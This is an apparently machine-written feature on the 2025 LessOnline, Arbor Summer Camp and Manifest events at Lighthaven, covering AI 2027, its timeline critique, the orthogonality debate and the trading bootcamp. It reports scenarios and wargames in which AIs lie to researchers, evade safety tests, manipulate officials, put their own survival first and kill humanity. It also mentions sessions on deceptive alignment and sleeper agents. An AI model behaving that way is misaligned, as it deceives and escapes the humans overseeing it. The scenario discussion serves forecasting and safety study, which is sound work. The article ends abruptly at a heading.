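# LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest at Lighthaven in 2025

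## Three linked events at one Berkeley venue

LessOnline, Arbor Summer Camp and Manifest ran back to back from 30 May to 8 June 2025 at Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. LessOnline (30 May to 1 June) was a weekend for bloggers and their readers. Arbor Summer Camp (2 to 6 June) was a week of workshops and bootcamps. Manifest (6 to 8 June) was a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

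All three events came out of the rationalist community, which formed around the web forum LessWrong. Rationalists care about reasoning clearly and assigning probabilities to their beliefs, and many think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity.

The events had more than one organiser. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs Lighthaven and put on LessOnline. It says the only other event it directly organised in 2025 was Inkhaven, a November residency at which 41 writers published a blog post every day. Outside groups ran nearly everything else on the campus. Manifest is the festival of Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, and Manifund, a related funding nonprofit. Manifest (2024), the festival's website for the previous year, lists both as hosts.

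Arbor Summer Camp's website names the teachers for each workshop but no organiser. An outside group presumably ran the camp, since Lightcone leaves it out of its own short list.

### How the season came about

Manifest came first. About 250 people attended it over a weekend in September 2023 at Lighthaven, which had opened that year. The median score on the feedback form was 10 out of 10, from 152 responses, according to Manifold (2024). When Manifold's team approached Lightcone about a second festival, they suggested opening the campus for a summer camp in the days before or after. Lightcone then decided to hold a related gathering the weekend before Manifest, which became LessOnline.

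The first full season ran from 31 May to 9 June 2024. Manifold and Lightcone ran the camp together and organised it lightly. They supplied the space, and attendees worked side by side during the day and held workshops, games and fireside talks in the evening. Manifold argued that people who keep running into each other over ten days may form friendships and collaborations that a weekend would not produce. It called the plan an experiment and offered $200 off to anyone who bought tickets to all three events.

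The 2025 season kept the order of events but gave the camp a proper timetable, with about a dozen workshops in parallel. Manifest (2026) announced a third season at Lighthaven, with LessOnline on 5 to 7 June 2026, the camp on 8 to 11 June and Manifest on 12 to 14 June. LessOnline offered an all-access ticket for 2026 at $1,250, rising to $1,500.

### Lighthaven and its finances

Lighthaven covers about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley and has lecture spaces, some bedrooms, fire pits and many small nooks for conversation. LessWrong's *Lighthaven* describes it as a campus for events and programmes that aim to improve humanity's long-term future. Besides the festivals, it has housed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

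Lighthaven nearly pays for itself. In 2025, its busiest year so far, the campus cost about $3.6 million to run and brought in about $3.2 million, mostly from clients who rented the space. Lightcone covered the remaining $400,000 from donations. The costs include $1 million of mortgage interest, without which Lighthaven would have had a surplus of roughly $600,000.

Lightcone's other work, including LessWrong, earns little and used up another $1.7 million of donations. The organisation also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. Altogether it spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donors made up almost exactly that amount, leaving a thin margin for the venue all three events depend on. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone warned that it expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

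### Markets, timelines and p(doom)

A prediction market, a term used at these events, is a market in contracts that pay out if a specified outcome occurs. If a contract that pays $1 when a certain candidate wins an election trades at $0.65, the price implies a 65% chance of winning. A trader who thinks the real chance is 80% can buy at 65 cents and make an average of 15 cents if they are right, and such purchases push the price up. A trader who thinks 65% is too high has reason to sell, which pushes the price down. The price therefore combines what traders know, although fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money can all move it away from their actual estimate.

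AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching the best human experts. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Two common ways to summarize that spread as one date are the mode, which is the single most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The median is usually later than the mode because progress could stall for decades, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates.

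A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as doom and often don't specify a deadline. Timelines are a separate matter, because someone can expect superhuman AI within three years and still think it will probably go well.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most talked-about piece of writing on AI timelines that spring, came out on 3 April 2025, eight weeks before LessOnline opened. It told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, and Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo gave a talk at LessOnline, and the camp's programme listed him as leading a tabletop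 exercise on the scenario.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described each contributor's role. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when he and Kokotajlo were nearly alone on the project. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on it than the others, but he rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to their success.

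AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026, its AI agents go from unreliable to useful, especially at writing code, and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they automate coding, which begins a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. According to the summary on the scenario's website, research runs at 4 times the human-only pace once AI can code better than people, 25 times once it can replace AI researchers, and 2,000 times at full superintelligence.

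Meanwhile, China steals the company's model, which cuts the American lead to a few months. OpenBrain's AI also develops long-term goals its makers never intended and works to pass them on to its successors. Researchers then discover that it has been lying to them about research that could expose it. The news leaks, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

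The committee's vote leads to one of two endings. If it votes to race on, the AI wins everyone's trust, spreads through the government and the military, and helps to build a huge robot economy. In 2030, once it no longer needs people, it kills them with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, outside researchers come in and OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. The company ends up with a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. Humanity survives, but a small committee holds enormous power.

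The second ending is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a version in which things go well even if a pause of two or three months is too short to solve the problem, but they could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

Lightcone worked on the website and presentation, and claims about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact. The site has had more than 9 million views, and Lightcone guesses that articles and videos about it reached around 100 million people. Lightcone also thinks the scenario's timelines are too short.

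#### The argument over the timelines

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the code behind one of AI 2027's supporting forecasts, the date at which AI becomes a "superhuman coder", rather than the story itself.

One of the two methods in that forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person needs for the task. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. On one curve, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. On the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.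 The forecasters considered the two curves about equally likely. Ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, take 45 months on the first curve and about 29 on the second.

The problem with the second curve is that the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, regardless of where it started. The time elapsed after n doublings is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, which never exceeds 45 however large n gets. As titotal showed, even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10%, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model, and titotal found their reasons for choosing this curve weak.

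Lifland, who had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted some of it. In a revision on 8 June, he added uncertainty to the 10% figure, and he agreed to drop one argument that pointed the wrong way. He rejected the idea that such modelling has little value and kept the accelerating curve. His later model puts 90% of its weight on some version of that curve.

He reasons that an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually reach infinity. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

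That is a fair reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not show when, and the forecast was meant to give a date. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and that he based it largely on his own intuitions about how much harder long tasks are, with some weight on past data.

The authors had never relied completely on the model, so their beliefs were damaged less than the model was. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027, the year in the title, had been their most likely year for general AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

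#### Where the forecasts stand now

For several months after the 2025 season, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved toward their critics' views. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports their median dates for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

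Then the forecasts began moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a small change in August, and a larger one followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

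The biggest reason was METR's new estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take the estimate to mean that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

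## LessOnline, 30 May to 1 June

More than 600 people attended LessOnline in 2025, and Lightcone Infrastructure describes the event as its biggest so far. The guests included Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to the rationalist community, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI. Others were less closely tied to that community, such as the economist Scott Sumner and Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software.

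### How the weekend worked

Lightcone admitted invited writers free and sold tickets to their readers. Early tickets for 2025 cost $450, according to the organisers' announcement, *LessOnline 2025* (2025). The 2024 announcement, *A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet*, set the price at $400 minus one cent for each point of the buyer's LessWrong karma, the score users build up from votes on their posts. Someone with 10,000 points would have paid $300.

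Anyone with a ticket could put a session on the shared schedule without first showing that people wanted it. nomagicpill (2025), a blogger who attended, found that some talks therefore drew far more people than others. In an undated copy of the festival's website, Ben Pace of Lightcone suggests debates, workshops, singalongs and "memo sessions", in which a small group reads a short essay and then questions its author, ideally about a claim that some people in the room reject.

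The official theme for 2025 was "Original Seeing". It comes from a passage in Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that Yudkowsky quotes in his essays. In it, a student who can think of nothing to say about her town starts writing once her teacher tells her to describe one building, beginning with a single brick. The organisers encouraged hosts to work the idea into their sessions, but they expected the weekend to be mostly like the previous LessOnline, with more people.

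At the opening, Pace told everyone to skip as many sessions as they could and talk in small groups instead. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, an essay written a week later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says Pace advised this because the conversations were better and the session rooms were too small. Aaronson thought the conversations all over the grounds were the real point of the conference. Walking from one building to another could take him hours, because people kept reading his name tag and stopping him to ask questions.

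Conversation came less easily to people without famous names. nomagicpill regretted spending the weekend chatting with whoever came along, because it could take five or ten minutes to leave a dull conversation politely. Attendees could search each other's profiles and ask a language model to suggest people to meet, and nomagicpill later wished they had. The organisers also set aside an hour of silence across the campus on Sunday for people who wanted a rest from talking.

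### Kokotajlo on AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a presentation on AI 2027 and took questions. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), a biologist who had just finished a PhD at Harvard describes asking him what was the most important thing to work on apart from AI. Kokotajlo answered, "Prediction markets, to predict AI better."

That answer is still about AI, which suggests how completely the subject dominates his priorities. The biologist had different priorities. They also thought superintelligence was likely within ten years, but they put the chance that the current boom would stall first at about a third, and thought that was enough to justify biology research that might take 20 years to produce results.

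In a comment on his blog just before the festival, Aaronson wrote that the scenario's pace felt aggressive, especially toward the end, but that he couldn't rule it out. He added that the AI of 2025 would have seemed insane to him a decade earlier.

### The orthogonality thesis

Aaronson also discussed the orthogonality thesis in a public conversation with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares and Yudkowsky were about to publish a book arguing that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, and much of the book's argument depends on that thesis.

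No recording of the conversation seems to be public. Aaronson's views are clear from his blog. The best guide to Soares's views is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Aaronson summarised from a draft in a post of the same name.

The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. The standard example is an AI far smarter than Einstein that cares only about making paperclips.

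The usual argument is that a planner has to predict what each action would lead to and rank the results. Intelligence makes it better at predicting, but better predictions don't determine which results to prefer. In principle, an engineer could replace "more happiness" with "more paperclips" in the ranking and leave the planner as capable as before.

Every intelligent creature we know of came from evolution on Earth, which may be one small branch of a much larger tree, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* puts it. The fact that clever humans often care about each other is therefore weak evidence about minds with a different origin.

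These arguments show that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The word "orthogonal" is misleading here because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". That is a much stronger claim, and if it were true, an advanced AI would be extremely unlikely to share human values.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced AI would end up with a strange goal that nobody intended and kill everyone while pursuing it. Their case also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as resources and power. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that making paperclips and curing disease would both require a large industrial base and materials science research. Aaronson replied that this was instrumental convergence, which people who fear AI already believe in.

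#### Aaronson's doubts

Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip-maker could exist. But in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, his fullest case on the subject, from March 2023, he rejected the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He proposed instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and good goals may point in quite different directions but are not at right angles.

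His main evidence is education, which he thinks has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If understanding had no effect on goals, education could not make anyone morally better. A paperclip-making AI would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson thinks this could happen, but that separating intelligence from goals to this extent would normally take some effort.

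He also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted better scientists. This is weak evidence. Several of the scientists he lists, such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, left Germany because the Nazis persecuted people of Jewish descent, so they had little choice about which side to join.

The education argument is better, but it also relies on humans. People who study moral philosophy already have some capacity for sympathy, and learning may work by extending that sympathy to more people. An AI without that capacity could understand the same books and remain unmoved.

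On the other hand, current AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing and may pick up some human values from it. Aaronson also suggests that future systems may have partial or changeable goals, rather than one goal that they pursue regardless of the consequences. The orthogonality thesis can't settle this dispute about which minds training will produce, because it is only about which minds are possible.

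By the time he met Soares, Aaronson sounded less sure. He wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He still doubted the book's scenario in which self-replicating nanotechnology consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days, because he expected practical bottlenecks. But he wanted governments to be more cautious about AI, and thought even someone who agreed with a quarter of the book would want the same.

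### Can anyone copy a conscious mind?

Aaronson had another argument that weekend with Alexander, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others about an idea from *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay Aaronson had written twelve years earlier.

Aaronson suspects that the laws of physics may be the reason nobody can copy a living brain exactly, run it again from the same point or rewind it, as anyone can with a computer program. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If chaotic activity in the brain amplifies microscopic quantum details until they affect what a person thinks, nobody can make a perfect copy of that person.

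Aaronson traces those details back to the initial state of the universe. He thinks they might be a clue to a deeper layer of the world that we would have to understand to explain free will and consciousness.

Aaronson raised the subject partly because he saw it as his biggest disagreement with other rationalists. Many of them believe that a mind consists of the right kind of computation, so a digital copy of a person would be conscious too. He did not record how Alexander or Carlsmith replied.

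Aaronson's argument needs two further steps. Someone would have to show that thought depends on quantum details that no one can copy, rather than on larger-scale activity that a computer could reproduce. Even then, it would not follow that a copyable mind has no experiences. Aaronson offers the idea only as a possible clue, which is about as much as the argument supports.

### Beyond AI

Many sessions had nothing to do with AI. Two that nomagicpill picked out were one where people could be fitted with reusable respirators for the next pandemic and one on how parents can already pay to select embryos with better genetic odds of health or intelligence. Another session was a beer tasting for people who dislike beer, and Sumner took questions about the 2008 financial crisis and Japan's monetary policy.

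Julia Wise hosted a session for parents, who worried about screens, schools and how much of their own lives to give up for their children. The biologist from Harvard spoke about growing human eggs from stem cells, and a friend spoke about engineering bacteria to live on Mars. The journalist Kelsey Piper joined current and former congressional staffers to discuss how moderate Democrats could win elections. The Fooming Shoggoths, the festival's AI-generated pop act, followed in the evening. Aaronson reports that it is very hard to dance to a song about Bayes' theorem without cringing.

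### The mood

The biologist guessed that 80% of attendees worked in software and that 80% of those worked on AI, which would put nearly two thirds of attendees in AI. *Notes from LessOnline 2025* describes the mood as "pretty grim", with people often asking each other for their p(doom). But Aaronson found that rationalists, despite their fears about AI, "don't act doomy" and are full of ideas for building a better world.

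These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The biologist was mostly describing what people talked about, while Aaronson was describing how they live. He wrote that many rationalists now have children, some of whom were running around the campus. A person can expect a catastrophe and still raise a family or enjoy a weekend with friends. The biologist had a great time and hoped to return in 2026, "assuming AI doesn't kill us all before then".

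Not everyone finds that combination easy. One person answered "Doom" when the organisers asked in 2024 for the worst thing about the festival.

### Is it a cult?

Aaronson's essay is mainly about why he now calls himself a rationalist, after avoiding the label for years. He had feared that colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him, and he had found the community's obsession with AI bizarre until AI's progress changed his mind. He now thinks the rationalists' biggest mistake about AI was to expect it too late and to overestimate how many new ideas it would need.

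He also worried that the community seemed a little like a cult, with Yudkowsky as its guru. Yudkowsky writes in parables and teaches that the fate of life on Earth depends on the few people who understand the danger.

Critics make the charge more bluntly. Two months after the festival, Cade Metz's New York Times article *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) described Lighthaven as a temple to the pursuit of AI. It quoted Greg M. Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who had watched the movement grow at the university. Given the billions at stake and the lives affected, Epstein asked, "how much more cult-y does it have to be"? He added that cultish religions get people to ignore common sense about present problems and think about a fantastical future instead. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* repeated his remarks and also brought up Jim Jones and the Manson Family.

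Aaronson had already answered the general charge of cultishness, saying that what he saw at Lighthaven resembled a cult only as much as the Beatniks, the early Royal Society or any other community that believed in something. He said that people argued with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else, and that Soares, Mowshowitz and Alexander had largely replaced Yudkowsky as the community's leading voices.

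Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* supports Aaronson's view of Yudkowsky, who shows little interest in running a cult, spends time with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. But several people interviewed for the article thought his early essays provide the raw material for a cult. Readers can come away believing they have found an art of thinking that will solve all their problems and make them part of a small elite that shapes humanity's future.

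As the article's title implies, some rationalist groups did become cults. Such groups would be hard to find at a festival where hundreds of people argue openly and then go home. One commenter told Aaronson that he was seeing only the most sociable and successful rationalists, and that discovering Yudkowsky's ideas had made the commenter's own life worse. Aaronson's evidence shows that the festival wasn't a cult, but it doesn't rule out cults among other groups that grew out of the same ideas.

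Epstein's point about a fantastical future depends on whether the fears about AI are reasonable. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) pressed Metz on his claim that predictions of human-level AI rest on faith. Metz replied that nobody knows how to build such a system and that trends can stop. ZMD, who has also criticised the rationalists, pointed to METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that METR had also found that AI slowed programmers down.

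ZMD has the stronger case, because a forecast based on measurements isn't an act of faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. METR's later estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress also makes the slowdown result look dated.

### Compared with 2024

The first LessOnline, in 2024, seems to have had more technical AI research on its programme. Its schedule lists a session by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal. He also planned to cover sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger sets off bad behaviour. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had a session on "Figuring out the future", and Jesse Hoogland introduced singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding how neural networks learn.

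Sessions on the same Saturday included differing views on AI risk, such as "Why it's irrational to worry about AI doom" and a discussion of how to flourish in a doomed world. Viewing the 2025 schedule requires a login, so that year may have had research talks that attendees didn't write about.

Over 600 people attended LessOnline in 2025, up by about half from around 400 in 2024, when Lightcone sold over 300 tickets and most of the 100 or more invited writers came. When early tickets for 2025 went on sale, the attendance forecast on a Manifold market was 577.

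The main complaints in 2024 were about crowding and the difficulty of finding people for one-on-one conversations, and *LessOnline 2025* promised improvements on both. The eight spaces on the 2024 schedule had a combined limit of 337 people, and only one could hold 100. To reduce crowding, Lightcone finished renovating the last building on the campus, which added session rooms. The searchable profiles made it easier to find people to talk to, at least for those who used them.

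The extra rooms did not solve the crowding. The organisers told people that the rooms were too small, and a session on dating had standing room only. Someone who attended both years found the campus noticeably more crowded in 2025, with the main hall and courtyard packed while other areas were mostly empty. The venue's average rating was 9.1 out of 10, which Lightcone Infrastructure takes as a good sign about capacity, but people may simply like Lighthaven enough to put up with the crowds.

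The average overall rating hardly changed, from 8.7 in 2024 to 8.5 in 2025, when 360 people filled in the form. In January 2026, an attendee posted *LessOnline 2026 improvement ideas*, which suggested only minor changes, such as QR codes on name tags and discounts at a nearby hotel.

The finances improved more clearly. Lightcone made what it calls basic mistakes in 2024 and barely broke even. In 2025 it made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, or at most about $170 per attendee, and its core team did about half as much work. It now expects to keep running the festival every year.

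## Arbor Summer Camp, 2 to 6 June

Arbor Summer Camp ran on the five weekdays between LessOnline and Manifest. It consisted of twelve courses, which the organisers called "branches", running in parallel across the campus. They were workshops, bootcamps and games, usually spread over several days, and were based on the idea that people learn best by doing.

Teaching ran from 10:00 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 6:00. The organisers provided lunch and dinner and kept mealtimes free of classes so that people from different branches could meet. Evenings were free apart from optional activities open to anyone at the camp. A thirteenth branch, "Chill out", had "You?" listed as its teacher.

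People bought a ticket for a particular branch of the camp. The organisers priced most branches low because the teachers were running them for the first time. They cared more about getting feedback on material they might invest in later than about making a profit that week.

Ricki Heicklen, one of the teachers, runs a company called Arbor that teaches trading, so her company probably organised the camp.

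### The twelve branches

| Kind | Branch | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI and security | AI 2027 table-top exercise | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| | AI for Epistemics | Nicholas Dupuis |
| | GPU Programming | Sophia Wisdom |
| | Security Mindset | Twig Theis |
| Reasoning and forecasting | Trading Bootcamp | David Holt, Ricki Heicklen, Ross Rheingans-Yoo |
| | CFAR mini-workshop | Jack Carroll, Davis Kingsley |
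| | How to Run a Survey | Aella |
| Writing, founding and making things | How to Edit | Clara Collier, Jake Eaton |
| | Founder's Circle | Austin Chen, Patrick McKenzie, Ajeya Cotra |
| | Code Bloom | Yoav Tzfati |
| | Hacking Plants | Anthony Neil Tan |
| | Sketchy Tactics | Sy Etirabys |

In these titles, "epistemics" is rationalist shorthand for how people form beliefs, and "AI for epistemics" means using AI to help them form more accurate ones. GPUs are the chips used to train and run most advanced AI. "Security mindset" is the habit of asking how an attacker could break a system.

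Several teachers were well known for their work in the subjects they taught. Aella is a blogger who runs very large online surveys, Collier and Eaton edit the magazine Asterisk, and Chen co-founded Manifold.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, ran a small workshop at the camp. According to *New CFAR workshop pilot program* (Kingsley, 2025), it began when Davis Kingsley noticed that the camp was looking for sessions. Kingsley planned to teach a few classes alone, but other instructors joined and the classes grew into a workshop. CFAR normally keeps its workshops away from other groups, but this one shared a campus with many unrelated courses.

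It was the first workshop-like event CFAR had run in a while, and it made the staff want to do more. After further test sessions, CFAR announced a pilot programme of full workshops. The organisers had kept prices low for untested courses in the hope of results like this.

### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI 2027 table-top exercise was one of two branches the organisers described as already established. It is a role-playing game about the arrival of superhuman AI, developed by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads. The project does not seem to have published the rules, and nobody seems to have described the game at the camp in print or online, so the details below come from the project's general description and from people who played at other times.

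Each player plays someone with influence over AI. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a request for a developer, gives the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company as examples. The game described in Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* had about a dozen players. One played the president's chief of staff, another represented everyone who works on AI safety, and Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI.

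A round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months. Players choose what their characters do, and the person running the game decides what happens. In Adler's game, the AI became more capable each round, at the pace set out in AI 2027.

Adler rolled dice at the start to determine what the AI in the scenario wanted. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. Other possible results include AIs that share human values and AIs with a mixture of good and bad goals.

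Adler points out the limitation that none of the players is a superintelligence. A real one would probably think of better plans than they could.

#### How the games tend to end

Many of these games end with one person taking over the world, according to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), The Win-Win Podcast's interview with Kokotajlo. But results vary a lot with the starting conditions, as two variants of the exercise show.

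In the first variant, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality. It proposed an international agreement to pause AI development. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the US to support it. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily. The variant was called "Plan A", which is also the name of the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the world to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project drew on tabletop exercises when writing the proposal.

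In the second variant, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. The US was ahead in computing power and could expect to win the race if it refused a deal, so China had little to offer. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time.

The AIs in that second game gained much of their power through persuasion, well before they were superhumanly good at it. Every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited disagreements between the humans. The AI companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided.

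In another tabletop exercise, however, misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted that they could control it.

Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander* that he played the wargame before AI 2027 came out. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, he concluded from a game of this kind that players are strongly drawn to trusting their AIs and accepting that everyone is doomed if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. He also concluded that the outcome depends heavily on technical assumptions, especially about when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive.

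#### Does the game teach its own assumptions?

The AI Futures Project hopes the game will help players better understand how rapid AI development could unfold, but players may also come to believe the assumptions built into it. If the rules make superhuman AI arrive on AI 2027's schedule, playing the game provides no evidence that the schedule is right, but several hours of acting out a crisis can make such a crisis feel more likely.

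The person running the game adds their own assumptions, for example when they have to decide on the spot whether an AI succeeds in talking a president into something. One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that it depended too much on quick rulings. The game took more than six hours, and this player thought they had learned about as much from a different AI game that took an hour and a half. Someone who played the second variant was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

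This worry has a partial answer, since the dice leave open whether the AI is dangerous, players can reach endings that are not in AI 2027, and the team encourages people to write their own variants. Comparing variants is useful because it shows which assumptions matter. The two variants above suggest that a pause is much easier to arrange if the US wants one. However, they changed the politics, and running some games in which AI progress is slow would be the best way to answer the worry.

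Intelligence Rising, another game whose players represent governments and AI companies, has produced similar behaviour. Races usually develop between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is only weak support, because the game's designers also set out to simulate a race.

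The exercise is therefore more useful for testing plans than for forecasting. A player might discover, for example, that their plan needs China's agreement within three months, which is worth knowing even if AI 2027's dates are wrong.

The worry will matter more if the game spreads. The team has run it for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, according to a page from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The team wants millions of people to play an online version, in which language models could play the other characters and nobody from the team would need to be present.

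### Trading Bootcamp

The other established branch taught people to think like professional traders. It ran from Tuesday to Thursday, with an optional session on Friday morning, and cost $2,500. Arbor Summer Camp's *Trading Bootcamp* promised to help students find out what trading is and whether they like it and could become good at it. Most students on these courses have little or no experience.

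Heicklen, a former Jane Street trader, described her teaching in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, a Complex Systems interview that Patrick McKenzie filmed at Lighthaven just after the camp. Students start trading as soon as they walk in, before anyone has properly explained the rules. Each gets 2,000 "clips", a pretend currency, and tries to finish with as many as possible. On the last night, they bid their clips on goods and services that other students offer.

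Students also write programs that trade for them, often with help from AI. A student might be sure that a program will make a risk-free profit by buying in one market and selling at a higher price in another. Heicklen sets up markets where that is possible, and more often than not the program fails and the student doesn't know why. She then asks the student to write down what they expect the program to do in a simpler situation, creates that situation and compares the result with the prediction. They repeat this until they find the mistake.

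#### Adverse selection

One of the main lessons is adverse selection, which means that the opportunities still open to you tend to be worse than average, because other people have already taken the good ones or because someone who knows more than you wants you to accept. Heicklen's example is parking in her crowded part of New York, where an empty space usually has a fire hydrant next to it, because otherwise someone would probably have parked there already.

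The danger in a market is trading with people who know more than you do. In a made-up example, a contract will pay either $0 or $100 with equal probability, so it is worth $50 on average. A dealer offers to buy it at $45 and sell it at $55.

Traders who know nothing special pay $5 too much when they buy and get $5 too little when they sell, so the dealer makes an average of $5 from each of them. But some traders know the answer. They buy the contract for $55 if it will pay $100 and sell it for $45 if it will pay nothing, so the dealer loses $45 either way.

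If a fraction p of traders are informed, the dealer's average profit per trade is 5(1 − p) − 45p, or 5 − 50p dollars. This is zero when p is 10%, so the dealer loses money once more than one trader in ten knows the answer. With 20% informed, the dealer would have to buy at $40 and sell at $60 to break even. Those worse prices may drive away uninformed traders, which raises the informed share further.

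Using the same numbers, suppose uninformed traders buy and sell equally often and 10% of traders are informed. When someone wants to buy, the chance that the contract will pay $100 rises from 50% to 55%, so the contract is now worth $55 on average. The dealer has to allow for this when setting the selling price.

Trading can still make sense. Heicklen suggests looking for a reason why the opportunity is still there. A parking space is more promising if few other people are looking for one, or if the driver leaving it explains that they have an appointment across town. It also helps when the two sides want different things. A student who cares most about attention from the teacher should be happy to take the class that everyone else avoids.

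Adverse selection is also a reason to be suspicious of cheap courses. The camp's organisers joked that anyone suspicious of their low prices should consider Trading Bootcamp, which cost much more.

### Reception, and the camps before and after

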